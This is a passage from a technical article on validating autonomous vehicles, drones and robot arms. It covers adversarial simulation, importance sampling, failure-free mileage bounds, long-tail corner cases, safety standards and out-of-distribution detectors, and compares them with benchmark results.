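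Other failures were less informative. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases to be even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive traffic alerts before the first instruction and the simulator left out the effect of those alerts. The "most likely" failure is therefore most likely only under the model of disturbances, so people who know the system still have to check it.

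The researchers also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. Of 27,000 paths, 28 contained such a near-collision. When they reversed the search to find encounters in which only TCAS failed, 39 did. ACAS X warns later in some encounters, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time to react when aircraft climb or descend fast. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether a software update has made a robotaxi worse in situations the old version handled.

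### Why plain sampling needs so many runs

Neither kind of search gives the probability of a failure. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw disturbances from $p(x)$, run the simulation $N$ times and count. If the true probability is $p$, the variance of the observed share is $p(1-p)/N$, so the standard error relative to $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

For a relative error of 10%, $Np$ must be 100, which means the developer needs about 100 failures. If the robot fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. At one second per run, they would take a single computer more than three years, and the developer would have to repeat them after every software update. A million runs would have a 37% chance of containing no failures.

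One remedy is multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For the drone, the levels could be ever smaller distances from the power line. The method estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before and multiplies the results. Six levels with a probability of one in ten each give a product of one in a million. A probability of one in ten takes far fewer runs to estimate than one in a million. With independent samples, about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, would give an overall error of around 10%. In practice, the method produces new samples by altering earlier ones, so the samples are not independent and more runs are needed.

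### Importance sampling

Another remedy is to make dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. Let $q(x)$ be the new distribution and $I(x)$ equal 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $q$, in which each failure counts with the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. The estimate is therefore

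$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,I(x_i)$$

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the robotaxi crashes in 1% of those trips and never otherwise. The true crash probability is one in a million. In simulation, a developer makes the cut-in happen on one trip in ten. Each crash is weighted by the true cut-in probability divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. In 100,000 runs there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimated crash probability is 100 × 0.001 / 100,000, or one in a million. The error is about 10%, the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

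The method works only if $q$ gives some probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure. If the developer's simulation never includes a cyclist running a red light, the estimate will leave out those crashes, and the omission won't be visible in the result. A very small probability is almost as bad. If $q$ makes a type of crash 1,000 times rarer than it really is, most batches of runs won't contain it, and the first run that does will have a weight of 1,000 and raise the estimate sharply.

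The best $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probability. Finding it would require already knowing which runs fail and how likely they are, so developers approximate it. In the cross-entropy method, they sample from a first guess at $q$, select the most dangerous runs (often the worst 1% to 20%), fit a new distribution that makes such runs more likely, and repeat. The selected runs don't have to be failures, so the method can move $q$ toward failures before it has produced any.

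### Traffic trained to test a car

Traffic makes importance sampling harder because a trip contains many decisions by many drivers. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step, so a run of 100 steps has a weight of almost 14,000 if each ratio is 1.1, but about 0.00003 if each is 0.9. Making every driver slightly more aggressive all the time would therefore give very noisy estimates. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that changing only a few moments, and leaving the other traffic natural, greatly reduced the distance a car had to drive in a test.

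In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, which move to make and with what probability. The network's reward was based on the variance of the importance-sampling estimate. A crash with a large weight brought a large penalty, so the network learned to make the more probable crashes common in the test.

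Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because nearly all the training data showed uneventful driving. The "dense" version kept only the moments when a crash was realistically possible within a short time, such as one second, and joined them together. In a preliminary task, where the network was trained only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to raise the crash rate, while one trained on all the data did not.

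The table shows how many tests each method needed for an estimate within about 30% of the crash rate.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | About 100,000 |
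| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | About 100,000 |

The first figure can be checked with the formula for plain sampling. The natural crash rate was 1.58 in 10 million runs. A 90% confidence interval of ±30% requires a relative error of 0.3 / 1.645, or about 18%. Reaching that takes 30 crashes, or 190 million runs. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 300. After weighting, the rates of the different crash types and the impact speeds matched those in natural traffic to within the precision of the tests.

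On the test tracks, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, reacted to virtual vehicles. The simulator synchronised their movements with the car's. The natural-traffic figures for the tracks were calculated because it would be impossible to drive 25 million such tests.

In one variant, the network also collected its own training data. The crash rate rose steadily during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the true rate, so a high crash rate alone would have been misleading. The researchers avoided this problem by collecting the data with a separate, fixed method of choosing manoeuvres.

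Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates equal, on average, the results of simulated natural traffic. Whether those results equal the crash rate on real roads depends on the traffic model. The experiments varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or unusual objects. A crash rate from these tests therefore covers only part of a robotaxi's operational design domain.

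*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses one procedure to find failures, estimate their distribution as it finds them, and identify the most likely failure, which is at the distribution's peak. The 2024 work on state-dependent importance sampling makes the sampling distribution depend on the simulation's current state. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments.

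### When a simulated failure means little

A search can cause failures using any condition it is allowed to change, including ones that reveal little about the car. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent could set the weather, and it learned to create dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. The stop is a real weakness if the car's operational design domain includes dense fog, though an engineer could have found it with a single test. Otherwise, it shows only that the search space was too wide.

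Some of the crashes that Feng and colleagues generated in their preliminary task look equally artificial. In one, three vehicles controlled by a single network boxed in the car. One cut in from the front right, another moved over from behind on the left, and the third accelerated from behind on the right. Real drivers don't coordinate like this, although they could end up in the same positions by chance. In the full method, a crash that would almost never happen in natural traffic adds almost nothing to the estimate because of its importance weight, but falsification has no such correction.

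Developers can restrict the search in advance. Corso and colleagues mention a penalty for disturbances that break domain rules, which can make simulated drivers follow traffic laws. This removes absurd crashes, but also realistic ones caused by drivers who break the law. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, earlier work on generating corner cases takes another approach and looks for situations that are critical but possible to handle. A crash that no driver could have avoided gives the developer little to improve.

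Checking what the search has found is harder, and Rahmani and colleagues say that researchers often overlook whether the identified cases are relevant. The two most detailed studies above used different checks. Lee and colleagues grouped the near-collisions by hand, judged whether pilots would really fly that way, and discussed the results with the system's developers. They also noted that the aircraft might never have reached some of the starting positions. Feng and colleagues compared whole distributions of crashes and near misses with those from natural simulated traffic, then ran a real car on a track. Expert review can reject an implausible failure, and comparing distributions can detect an error in the weights, but neither would reveal a flaw common to both simulations, such as tyres with too much grip on wet asphalt. Engineers have to find such flaws by reproducing some of the failures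 with real vehicles or by comparing the simulator's output with recordings of similar events.

### Scenes that no car recorded

A search also can't find situations the simulator can't represent. One answer is to build the missing situations by hand. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) adds 32 corner cases to CARLA, an open driving simulator, including a suitcase falling from a car roof, a shopping cart rolling downhill and a pedestrian with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Engineers can change the timing and traffic density and choose from nine weather settings. The cases are repeatable and easy to understand, but somebody had to think of each one. The paper doesn't report results from testing a driving system on them.

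A learned world model is a neural network that generates what the robot's sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the robot does. A developer can describe a scene in words instead of programming every object in it. The driving software reacts to the generated images, the model generates the next images based on that reaction, and the cycle repeats.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. A simulation can start from a real recorded event and then continue with generated camera and lidar data. The company says the model can simulate events that are almost impossible to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Other examples are a flooded residential area and snow on a tropical road lined with palm trees. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps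 Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo contrasts its model with simulators trained only on a company's own driving data. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and further training converts that knowledge into lidar output for Waymo's sensors.

These are Waymo's claims about its own tool, and The Decoder's article reports them without testing them. Realistic pictures aren't enough to show that the tool is a good test. Calm floodwater, for example, may appear in real lidar data only as a gap. If the world model generated a solid surface there instead, the simulated car could detect a surface that a real car couldn't, or could miss the water because the gap was gone. An independent test could give the model the first seconds of a recorded flood, have it generate the rest, and compare the generated lidar data with the recording. It could also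 run the same driving software on both and compare when the software brakes. There may be no recordings to compare with for an elephant or a tornado, though, and the model is supposed to be most useful for such scenes.

World models are also better suited to some of the three aims than to others. They work well for falsification, where even one believable failure is useful. But when a developer asks for a scene with an elephant, the model doesn't estimate how often elephants appear on the road. Without that probability, the developer can't compute importance weights, and so can't convert a 5% crash rate in generated scenes into crashes per million miles.

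### Red teaming a robot arm

For robot arms, simulators often model contact, cloth and liquids poorly, and a learned policy can fail because of something as small as a new tablecloth. Testing on the real arm avoids these problems but takes a long time. Testing 20 changes to the surroundings, with 50 rollouts (complete attempts at the task) per change and two minutes per rollout, takes more than 33 hours.

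Red teaming means searching for conditions that make a system fail. In predictive red teaming, a technique from 2025, engineers try to predict which conditions will break a learned policy before running the robot arm in them. They take camera images from ordinary rollouts and use a generative image editor to change one factor at a time, for example by dimming the lights, adding a toy to the table or replacing the background. They then feed the edited images to the policy's vision network and measure how far the resulting internal representations are from those of the training images.

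An engineer can turn these distances into a predicted success rate by calibrating them on normal conditions. Suppose the arm normally succeeds in 90% of rollouts. The engineer sets a distance threshold that 10% of the normal images exceed. If 60% of the images exceed it after the engineer dims the lights, the predicted success rate is 40%. Dim light then ranks higher on the list of conditions in which to collect more demonstrations. Because the distances come from the policy's own network, two arms trained for the same task can have different lists.

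A vision-language-action model is a large learned policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so the search can also cover the wording of the instruction. "Put the pan in the sink" and "clear the pan off the sofa" may require the same motion, but the robot could succeed with one and fail with the other. People can write such variants, or a language model can generate them in large numbers. As with fog and cars, the variants need a check for plausibility, because testers learn little about the robot from an instruction that a person would also misunderstand.

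Edited images have a narrower use than a full simulation. They can show that a policy is sensitive to dim light, but not that a wet glass will slip from the gripper, because water changes the friction but hardly changes the picture. The prediction also assumes that unfamiliar images lead to failures, but a policy may ignore a brightly coloured background and fail because of a two-centimetre change in table height that hardly affects the image. Engineers therefore still need to run the real arm in some of the conditions, including a few with a high predicted success rate. If they test only the conditions ranked most likely to fail, they will find the false warnings but none of the weaknesses that the prediction missed.

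## How much remains unfound after testing?

When a search stops finding failures, either few are left or the search isn't covering the situations that cause them. Developers can judge how much danger remains by running the robot for a long time and seeing whether it fails.

### What failure-free miles prove

Suppose a robot fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile and its failures are independent. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After a clean record, a statistician can reject any rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

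$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The same formula applies to rollouts and flights. If a robot arm completes 300 rollouts without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but it would take more rollouts to show that.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an autonomous fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common,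 at 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers, so showing that the fleet's injury rate was no higher would take only about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

Fleets are now much larger. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But the company's data imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death over those miles, counted regardless of fault, and its software changed during that time.

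Koopman (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 2016 paper dated, partly because every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. If each week's software counted as a new system, 4 million miles without a death would show only that its death rate was below 75 per 100 million miles, or 69 times the human rate. Treating every update as a new system is too strict, since an update rarely changes everything, but it is hard to say how many of the old miles should still count. Ladkin (2025) replied in the same discussion that nothing about the calculation was dated. Koopman's objections strengthen its conclusion that nobody could prove safety this way, which two pairs of aerospace researchers, Butler and Finelli and Littlewood and Strigini, had reached almost a quarter of a century earlier.

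### Two fleets with the same test record

A clean record also doesn't show whether fixing the failures found in testing will make a robot much safer. Koopman (2018) illustrated this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

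After a billion test miles, the first fleet has met every kind of surprise about ten times, and its developers may have fixed them all. The second fleet has met only 1% of its kinds, so even if every fix works, it still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The table repeats the calculation at 4 million miles a week. It assumes that surprises arrive at random and that each fix removes exactly one kind.

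| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Time between meetings with one particular kind | 25 weeks | About 480 years |
| Kinds met in 271.3 million miles | 93% | 0.27% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing those | 15 million | 1.003 million |
| Kinds met in 1 billion miles (4.8 years) | Almost all | 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing those | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The second fleet would need 333 years to encounter half of its kinds of corner case. A fleet ten times the size would need 33 years, and the roads would change in that time.

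Real surprises probably include both common and very rare kinds, in which case early progress is misleading. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 of the more common kinds and half from 50,000 of the very rare ones. The first billion miles of testing and fixing would double the distance between surprises, to 2.02 million miles. The second billion would raise it only to 2.04 million. This levelling-off is the ceiling in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where Koopman argues that a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare kinds that together make up much of the risk, could keep driving, failing and fixing from ever achieving acceptable safety.

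Simulated miles don't remove this limit, because even a billion of them only test how a car responds to known situations and add no experience of unknown ones. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), also by Koopman, describes a self-driving test car taken to Australia. The car estimated distances to animals by assuming that their feet were on the ground, so its estimates were wrong when it met kangaroos. Simulation would have revealed this error only if somebody had put a kangaroo in the simulator.

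### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Without any fixes, both of Koopman's fleets would record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so developers can't tell from the total which situation they are in. They can tell by counting how often each kind of surprise repeats. In the first fleet, practically every kind would appear several times. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind.

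The statistician I. J. Good published a way of using such counts in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let $N$ be the number of surprises recorded and $N_1$ the number of kinds recorded exactly once. The chance that the next surprise will be of an unseen kind is then approximately

$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a company's delivery drones record 200 surprises of 60 different kinds. Gusts between buildings account for 31 of the surprises and birds for 18, while 24 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be a new kind is 24 / 200, or 12%. If the drones meet a surprise every 10,000 flights, they should meet a new kind about every 83,000 flights.

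The formula works because one of the 200 records, removed at random, can be treated as the next surprise. It will be new to the other 199 only if its kind appeared once, and the chance of that is exactly 24 in 200. The formula doesn't give the number of unseen kinds, which could be 50 or 50,000, or how dangerous they are.

It also depends on several assumptions that a robot fleet can easily break:

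- Future surprises must come from the same mixture as past ones. Moving the drones to a coastal city breaks this, as does a new season.
- The surprises must be independent. In their 2019 paper on safety arguments, Koopman, Kane and Black list events that hit many vehicles at once, including blizzards, clock changes and Halloween costumes. If one storm strands 20 drones, the log shows 20 repeats of one kind, which makes the unseen share look smaller. Counting the storm as one event avoids this.
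- Engineers must sort surprises consistently. "Animal" gives fewer single sightings than "goose", "heron" and "escaped parrot".
- The log must include surprises that the robot now handles. If developers fix each kind after its first appearance and record only failures, every fixed kind stays at one sighting and the estimate stays close to 100% however good the fixes are.

A developer can also track how often new kinds of corner case appear. Koopman recommends this, but warns that a million miles without a new kind mainly shows that further driving has become an expensive way to find more. By the formula for failure-free miles, the rate could still be as high as three new kinds per million miles, or 12 a week for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week.

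### Can patching cases ever finish?

Koopman thinks developers can't catch every corner case, because ordinary objects and local customs combine in practically endless ways. He also doubts that every fix works, speculating that end-to-end learned driving may make it hard to work out which training data would remove an unwanted behavior.

John Wentworth makes a more general argument in the online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?*. Once engineers have fixed the simple problems in a complicated system, the remaining ones come from interactions between several parts. With 100 subsystems and problems that involve six at a time, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong. Each is different, so fixing one does not fix the others. His count is too high because it treats the same six subsystems in a different order as a new case, but there are still about 1.2 billion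 distinct groups of six, far too many to fix one by one.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replies that possible failures can be numerous without being likely, so most of the 1.2 billion groups may never cause trouble. The commenter's example of a real failure is a single classification error, in which a car mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Another participant points out that a product needs a failure rate below some threshold, which may be very low but isn't zero, and that testing can sometimes achieve this. Koopman agrees that catching everything was never the right goal and says the test is whether people can accept the remaining risk.

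The more important reply is that one repair can cover many cases. A car that avoids any solid object in its path doesn't need separate fixes for a sofa, a suitcase and a kangaroo. A participant in the same discussion argues that an AI system that generalises well would also handle the long tail well. Suppose that the 100,000 kinds in Koopman's second fleet fall into families of equal size, and that fixing one member of a family fixes the rest.

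| Kinds covered by one fix | Families | Families met in 1 billion miles | Miles per surprise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | Almost all | 22 billion |

Fixes that cover ten kinds hardly help the second fleet, but it would become like the first if they covered a thousand. So the disagreement is largely about how many kinds a typical fix covers, which developers can measure. They could train a car on deer and loose dogs, keep kangaroos and escaped horses out of the training data, and compare its failures on the held-out animals before and after the training. If failures fall only for the animals in the training data, Wentworth's view is closer to the truth. The held-out cases have to be very different from the training cases, though, since a general rule for solid objects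 won't help with floodwater or a construction worker's stop sign.

Moving unchanged software to a new city would be a larger test. If the general model is good, the rate of new surprises should rise only a little. Waymo's results from Atlanta, where its crash rates stayed well below those of human drivers, are some evidence for this. The evidence is limited because the company could have found and fixed local cases before carrying passengers, and because a crash rate doesn't count surprises that ended harmlessly. Waymo also reports no crashes with serious injuries in 5.4 million miles there, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers, but a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

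### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 requires the chance of meeting unknown hazardous scenarios to be low enough, so a developer has to decide what "low enough" means. If the limit is one such scenario per 10 million miles, the developer needs about 30 million representative miles without one, by the formula above. According to *Coverage Driven Metrics*, developers who follow the standard look for corner cases, reduce the risk from each, and continue until they think they have found enough. They then measure progress as the percentage of cases covered, but nobody knows the total number of cases. Koopman considers this approach good for driver assistance, where a system that catches nine out of ten human mistakes still helps, but insufficient for a driverless car, where no driver can step in when the system fails.

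UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer must also monitor safety performance indicators for signs that the argument is wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post by Koopman, who helped write the standard, defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. "The front camera misses 1% of pedestrians" isn't an indicator, because it doesn't include a limit based on how many misses the other sensors can make up for. Exceeding such a limit would show that the claim is false, and the developer would then have to repair the argument as well as the software.

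A single incident doesn't necessarily disprove a safety claim. In Koopman's example, the budget is one incident of some type per 100 million km, so a single incident may be the one the budget allows. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet covers that distance in about 16 weeks. If the true rate is on budget, the chance of four or more incidents in that time is about 2%, so four would be a reasonable alarm threshold. But if the true rate were three times the budget, the fleet would still have a 65% chance of staying below four. Counting incidents is therefore a slow way to discover that a safety case is wrong. Developers also need indicators that change earlier, such as missed detections by a single sensor.

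Waymo uses field data in a similar way. It says it uses its safety case to determine whether a new version is safe enough to release, and crash statistics to check that process afterwards. Such a check protects people only if the developer responds before a near miss becomes a crash. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that a developer could argue it will find and fix unusual events quickly enough to keep losses small, but they note that correlated events can defeat this argument. If a defect appears once in a million miles and a fix takes two weeks, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will encounter it about eight more times before the fix arrives. If a flood triggers the defect, hundreds of cars could encounter it in one evening.

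## How can a robot tell that what it senses is unfamiliar?

To notice the corner cases that developers missed, a runtime monitor can use a detector, which consists of a score and a threshold. The score $s(x)$ is a number that should rise as the input $x$ becomes less like the training data. With a threshold $\tau$, the condition for an alarm is

$$s(x) > \tau$$

A lower threshold catches more strange inputs but causes more false alarms. No threshold works well if the score doesn't separate strange inputs from familiar ones. For example, if a kangaroo and a pedestrian get the same score, the detector has to flag both or neither.

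### Confidence, evidence and disagreement

The simplest score uses the output of a classifier the robot already has. The classifier gives each known class $k$ a value $z_k$, and a function called softmax converts these values into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The score is one minus the largest probability. An object that resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist gets a high score because the probability is split between those two classes. An unknown object may also get a high score, but this isn't guaranteed.

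A robot often doesn't detect that what it senses is unfamiliar. Suppose a car's classifier is trained to recognize only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and it gives a kangaroo scores of 2, 6 and 1 for those classes. Softmax, which converts the scores to probabilities, then gives a 97.6% probability that the kangaroo is a pedestrian. Scores of −6, −2 and −7 would indicate a much weaker resemblance to every class, but they give the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers often assign high probabilities to wrong classes on out-of-distribution inputs.

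Evidential uncertainty keeps the overall level that softmax discards. The network outputs a positive number $\kappa_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. The score is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa_k}$$

In a common version, each $\kappa_k$ is one plus the evidence for that class. With three classes and no evidence, each $\kappa_k$ is 1 and the score is 3 / 3 = 1. If the $\kappa_k$ values are 50, 50 and 1, the score is 3 / 101, or about 0.03. The score is low because the object is of a familiar kind, even though its class is ambiguous. The score works only if the network outputs little evidence for unfamiliar objects, and training on normal images alone doesn't ensure that.

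Developers can also train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. The networks learn to give similar answers on familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as the unfamiliarity score. Five networks that estimate a drone's height might all give about 10 m over grass, but anything from 4 to 15 m over a lake. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and running five takes about five times as much computing as running one.

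### Distance, density and reconstruction

The inner layers of a network convert an image, or a patch of one, into a list of numbers called features. If familiar inputs have similar features, distance from them can serve as a score. The Mahalanobis distance compares a feature vector $z$ with the mean $\mu$ of the training features and takes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into account:

$$d_M^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

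Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A point that lies 2 above the mean in both features has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A point that lies 2 above the mean in one feature and 2 below in the other is just as far from the mean by ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9 because it breaks the usual pattern.

The formula assumes that normal data form a single cluster. If half of a drone's training images come from midday and half from midnight, their mean lies somewhere around dusk, and a dusk image can get a low score even though the training data contain no dusk images. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance to actual training examples. The PixOOD detector saves memory by storing 1,000 representative points per class. It combines the distance to the nearest of these points with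 the classifier's output for that class (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*). All such distances depend on the features, though, and a network trained only to tell vehicles from people may discard the details that show an object is neither.

A robot can also estimate the probability density of normal features and flag inputs whose features have low density. Many recent detectors do this with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the features to a simple bell-shaped distribution. *FlowCLAS* (2024) reports that an existing flow-based detector did worse with features from a stronger network, possibly because the detector fitted fine visual detail and missed what the objects were.

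Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the copy a network makes by compressing the image and then rebuilding it. A network trained on normal images should rebuild familiar things more accurately than strange ones. But a plain grey box on the road is easy to rebuild even if no training image contained one, so the robot may miss it. Ordinary gravel is hard to rebuild, and De Martino and colleagues list complex and repetitive textures as a source of false alarms.

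### One score per image or one per pixel

Schmidt and colleagues used separate detectors for unknown objects and for changes to the whole image, such as fog. To detect fog and similar changes, they averaged the features over all positions and compared the result with the training images, using either the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour or a mixture of Gaussian distributions. They also tried averaging the evidential uncertainty of every pixel, with two existing networks, U3HS and Prior2Former.

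They trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather, and tested on other datasets. The table gives the AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one; guessing would give 50%.

| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbour | Mean uncertainty, U3HS | Mean uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
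| Indian roads | 99.8 | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| Bad weather and night (ACDC) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Rain | 99.1 | 98.9 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Artificial fog | 84.5 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

The features worked far better than the averaged uncertainty. An AUROC of 9.5 means that U3HS was usually less uncertain on Indian roads than on familiar streets. Schmidt and colleagues explain that averaging hides where the uncertain pixels are, and that both networks are built to find small unknown objects. Some of the near-perfect results may be due to the cameras, since the Indian images differ from Cityscapes in equipment as well as content. Scores were lower for the artificial fog, which was added to images of the same kind as Cityscapes.

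Schmidt and colleagues argue that fog is hard to detect mainly when it does little harm to a model's accuracy. As visibility fell from roughly 600 m to 300 m and then 150 m, the AUROC for detecting fog rose from 67.8 to 87.2 and then 98.5, while Prior2Former's accuracy at labelling pixels fell from 75.8 to 73.6 and then 68.5.

Their other fog experiment was less reassuring. They added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on roads, and tested whether the networks still found the obstacles. The first two rows show the share of normal pixels that each network wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

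| | No fog | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pixels flagged, U3HS | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Normal pixels flagged, Prior2Former | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| AUROC of the whole-image detector | – | 60.5 | 70.3 | 88.2 |

Prior2Former hardly changed, but U3HS got much worse. U3HS did worst in the lightest fog, where the whole-image detector was little better than guessing. A car using U3HS would have lost much of its ability to find obstacles, with no reliable warning that this had happened.

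The whole-image detector can't replace the search for objects either. When Schmidt and colleagues covered part of an image with a white box, they could not reliably detect boxes smaller than about 0.7% of the image. Obstacles in the Lost and Found dataset typically cover around 0.1%.

### Scores on road benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare pixel-level detectors on two benchmarks. *Fishyscapes* (2019) has a "Static" part, with objects pasted into Cityscapes images, and a part with real obstacles from the Lost and Found dataset. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an "AnomalyTrack" with unusual objects anywhere in the scene, many of them large, and an "ObstacleTrack" with small objects on the road.

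Both use two measures. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the anomalous pixels. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous ones, as in the fog test above. The table gives average precision, then FPR95, both in per cent. The SegmentMeIfYouCan results come from the comparison in *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026). The first row is that paper's own detector. UNO is an earlier detector that combines a network's uncertainty with a learned score for unknown objects.

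| Detector | ObstacleTrack | AnomalyTrack | Fishyscapes Lost & Found (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 95.5 / 0.04 | 95.9 / 4.1 | 81.3 / 11.0 |
| UNO | 93.2 / 0.2 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 81.8 / 1.3 |
| FlowCLAS | 94.2 / 0.1 | 94.3 / 6.6 | 88.8 / 0.7 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 / 0.3 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 40.6 / 8.9 |

No detector is best on every benchmark. SAFe leads on small obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan but flags many more normal pixels than UNO or FlowCLAS on Fishyscapes. This is partly due to a clean-up step in which a separate model outlines objects and SAFe gives each outline a single score. The step also removes alarms in areas labelled road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. On Fishyscapes, it raised average precision from 60.4 to 81.3 but also raised FPR95 from 2.5 to 11.0. Delić and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable, but it may well be a bad one for a safety monitor, which has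 to catch nearly everything, because a small obstacle that the outlining model counts as part of the road gets the lowest score in the image.

Good benchmark results also don't carry over reliably to new roads. On ISSU, a larger benchmark, Delić and colleagues' detector reached an average precision of only 32.1 for anomalies in the static subset when trained on Cityscapes, compared with 58.8 when trained on ISSU's own data.

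Many of the scores also cover only part of the image. De Martino and colleagues tested a version of PixOOD on Lost and Found and got an average precision of 87.46 when they counted only the road region, as the standard test does, but 0.20 when they counted the full frame. Obstacles make up about 0.12% of the pixels, so random scoring would get about 0.12. At the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, the detector also flagged 70% of normal pixels. A car can ignore alarms outside the road if it knows where the road is, but a drone has no such region.

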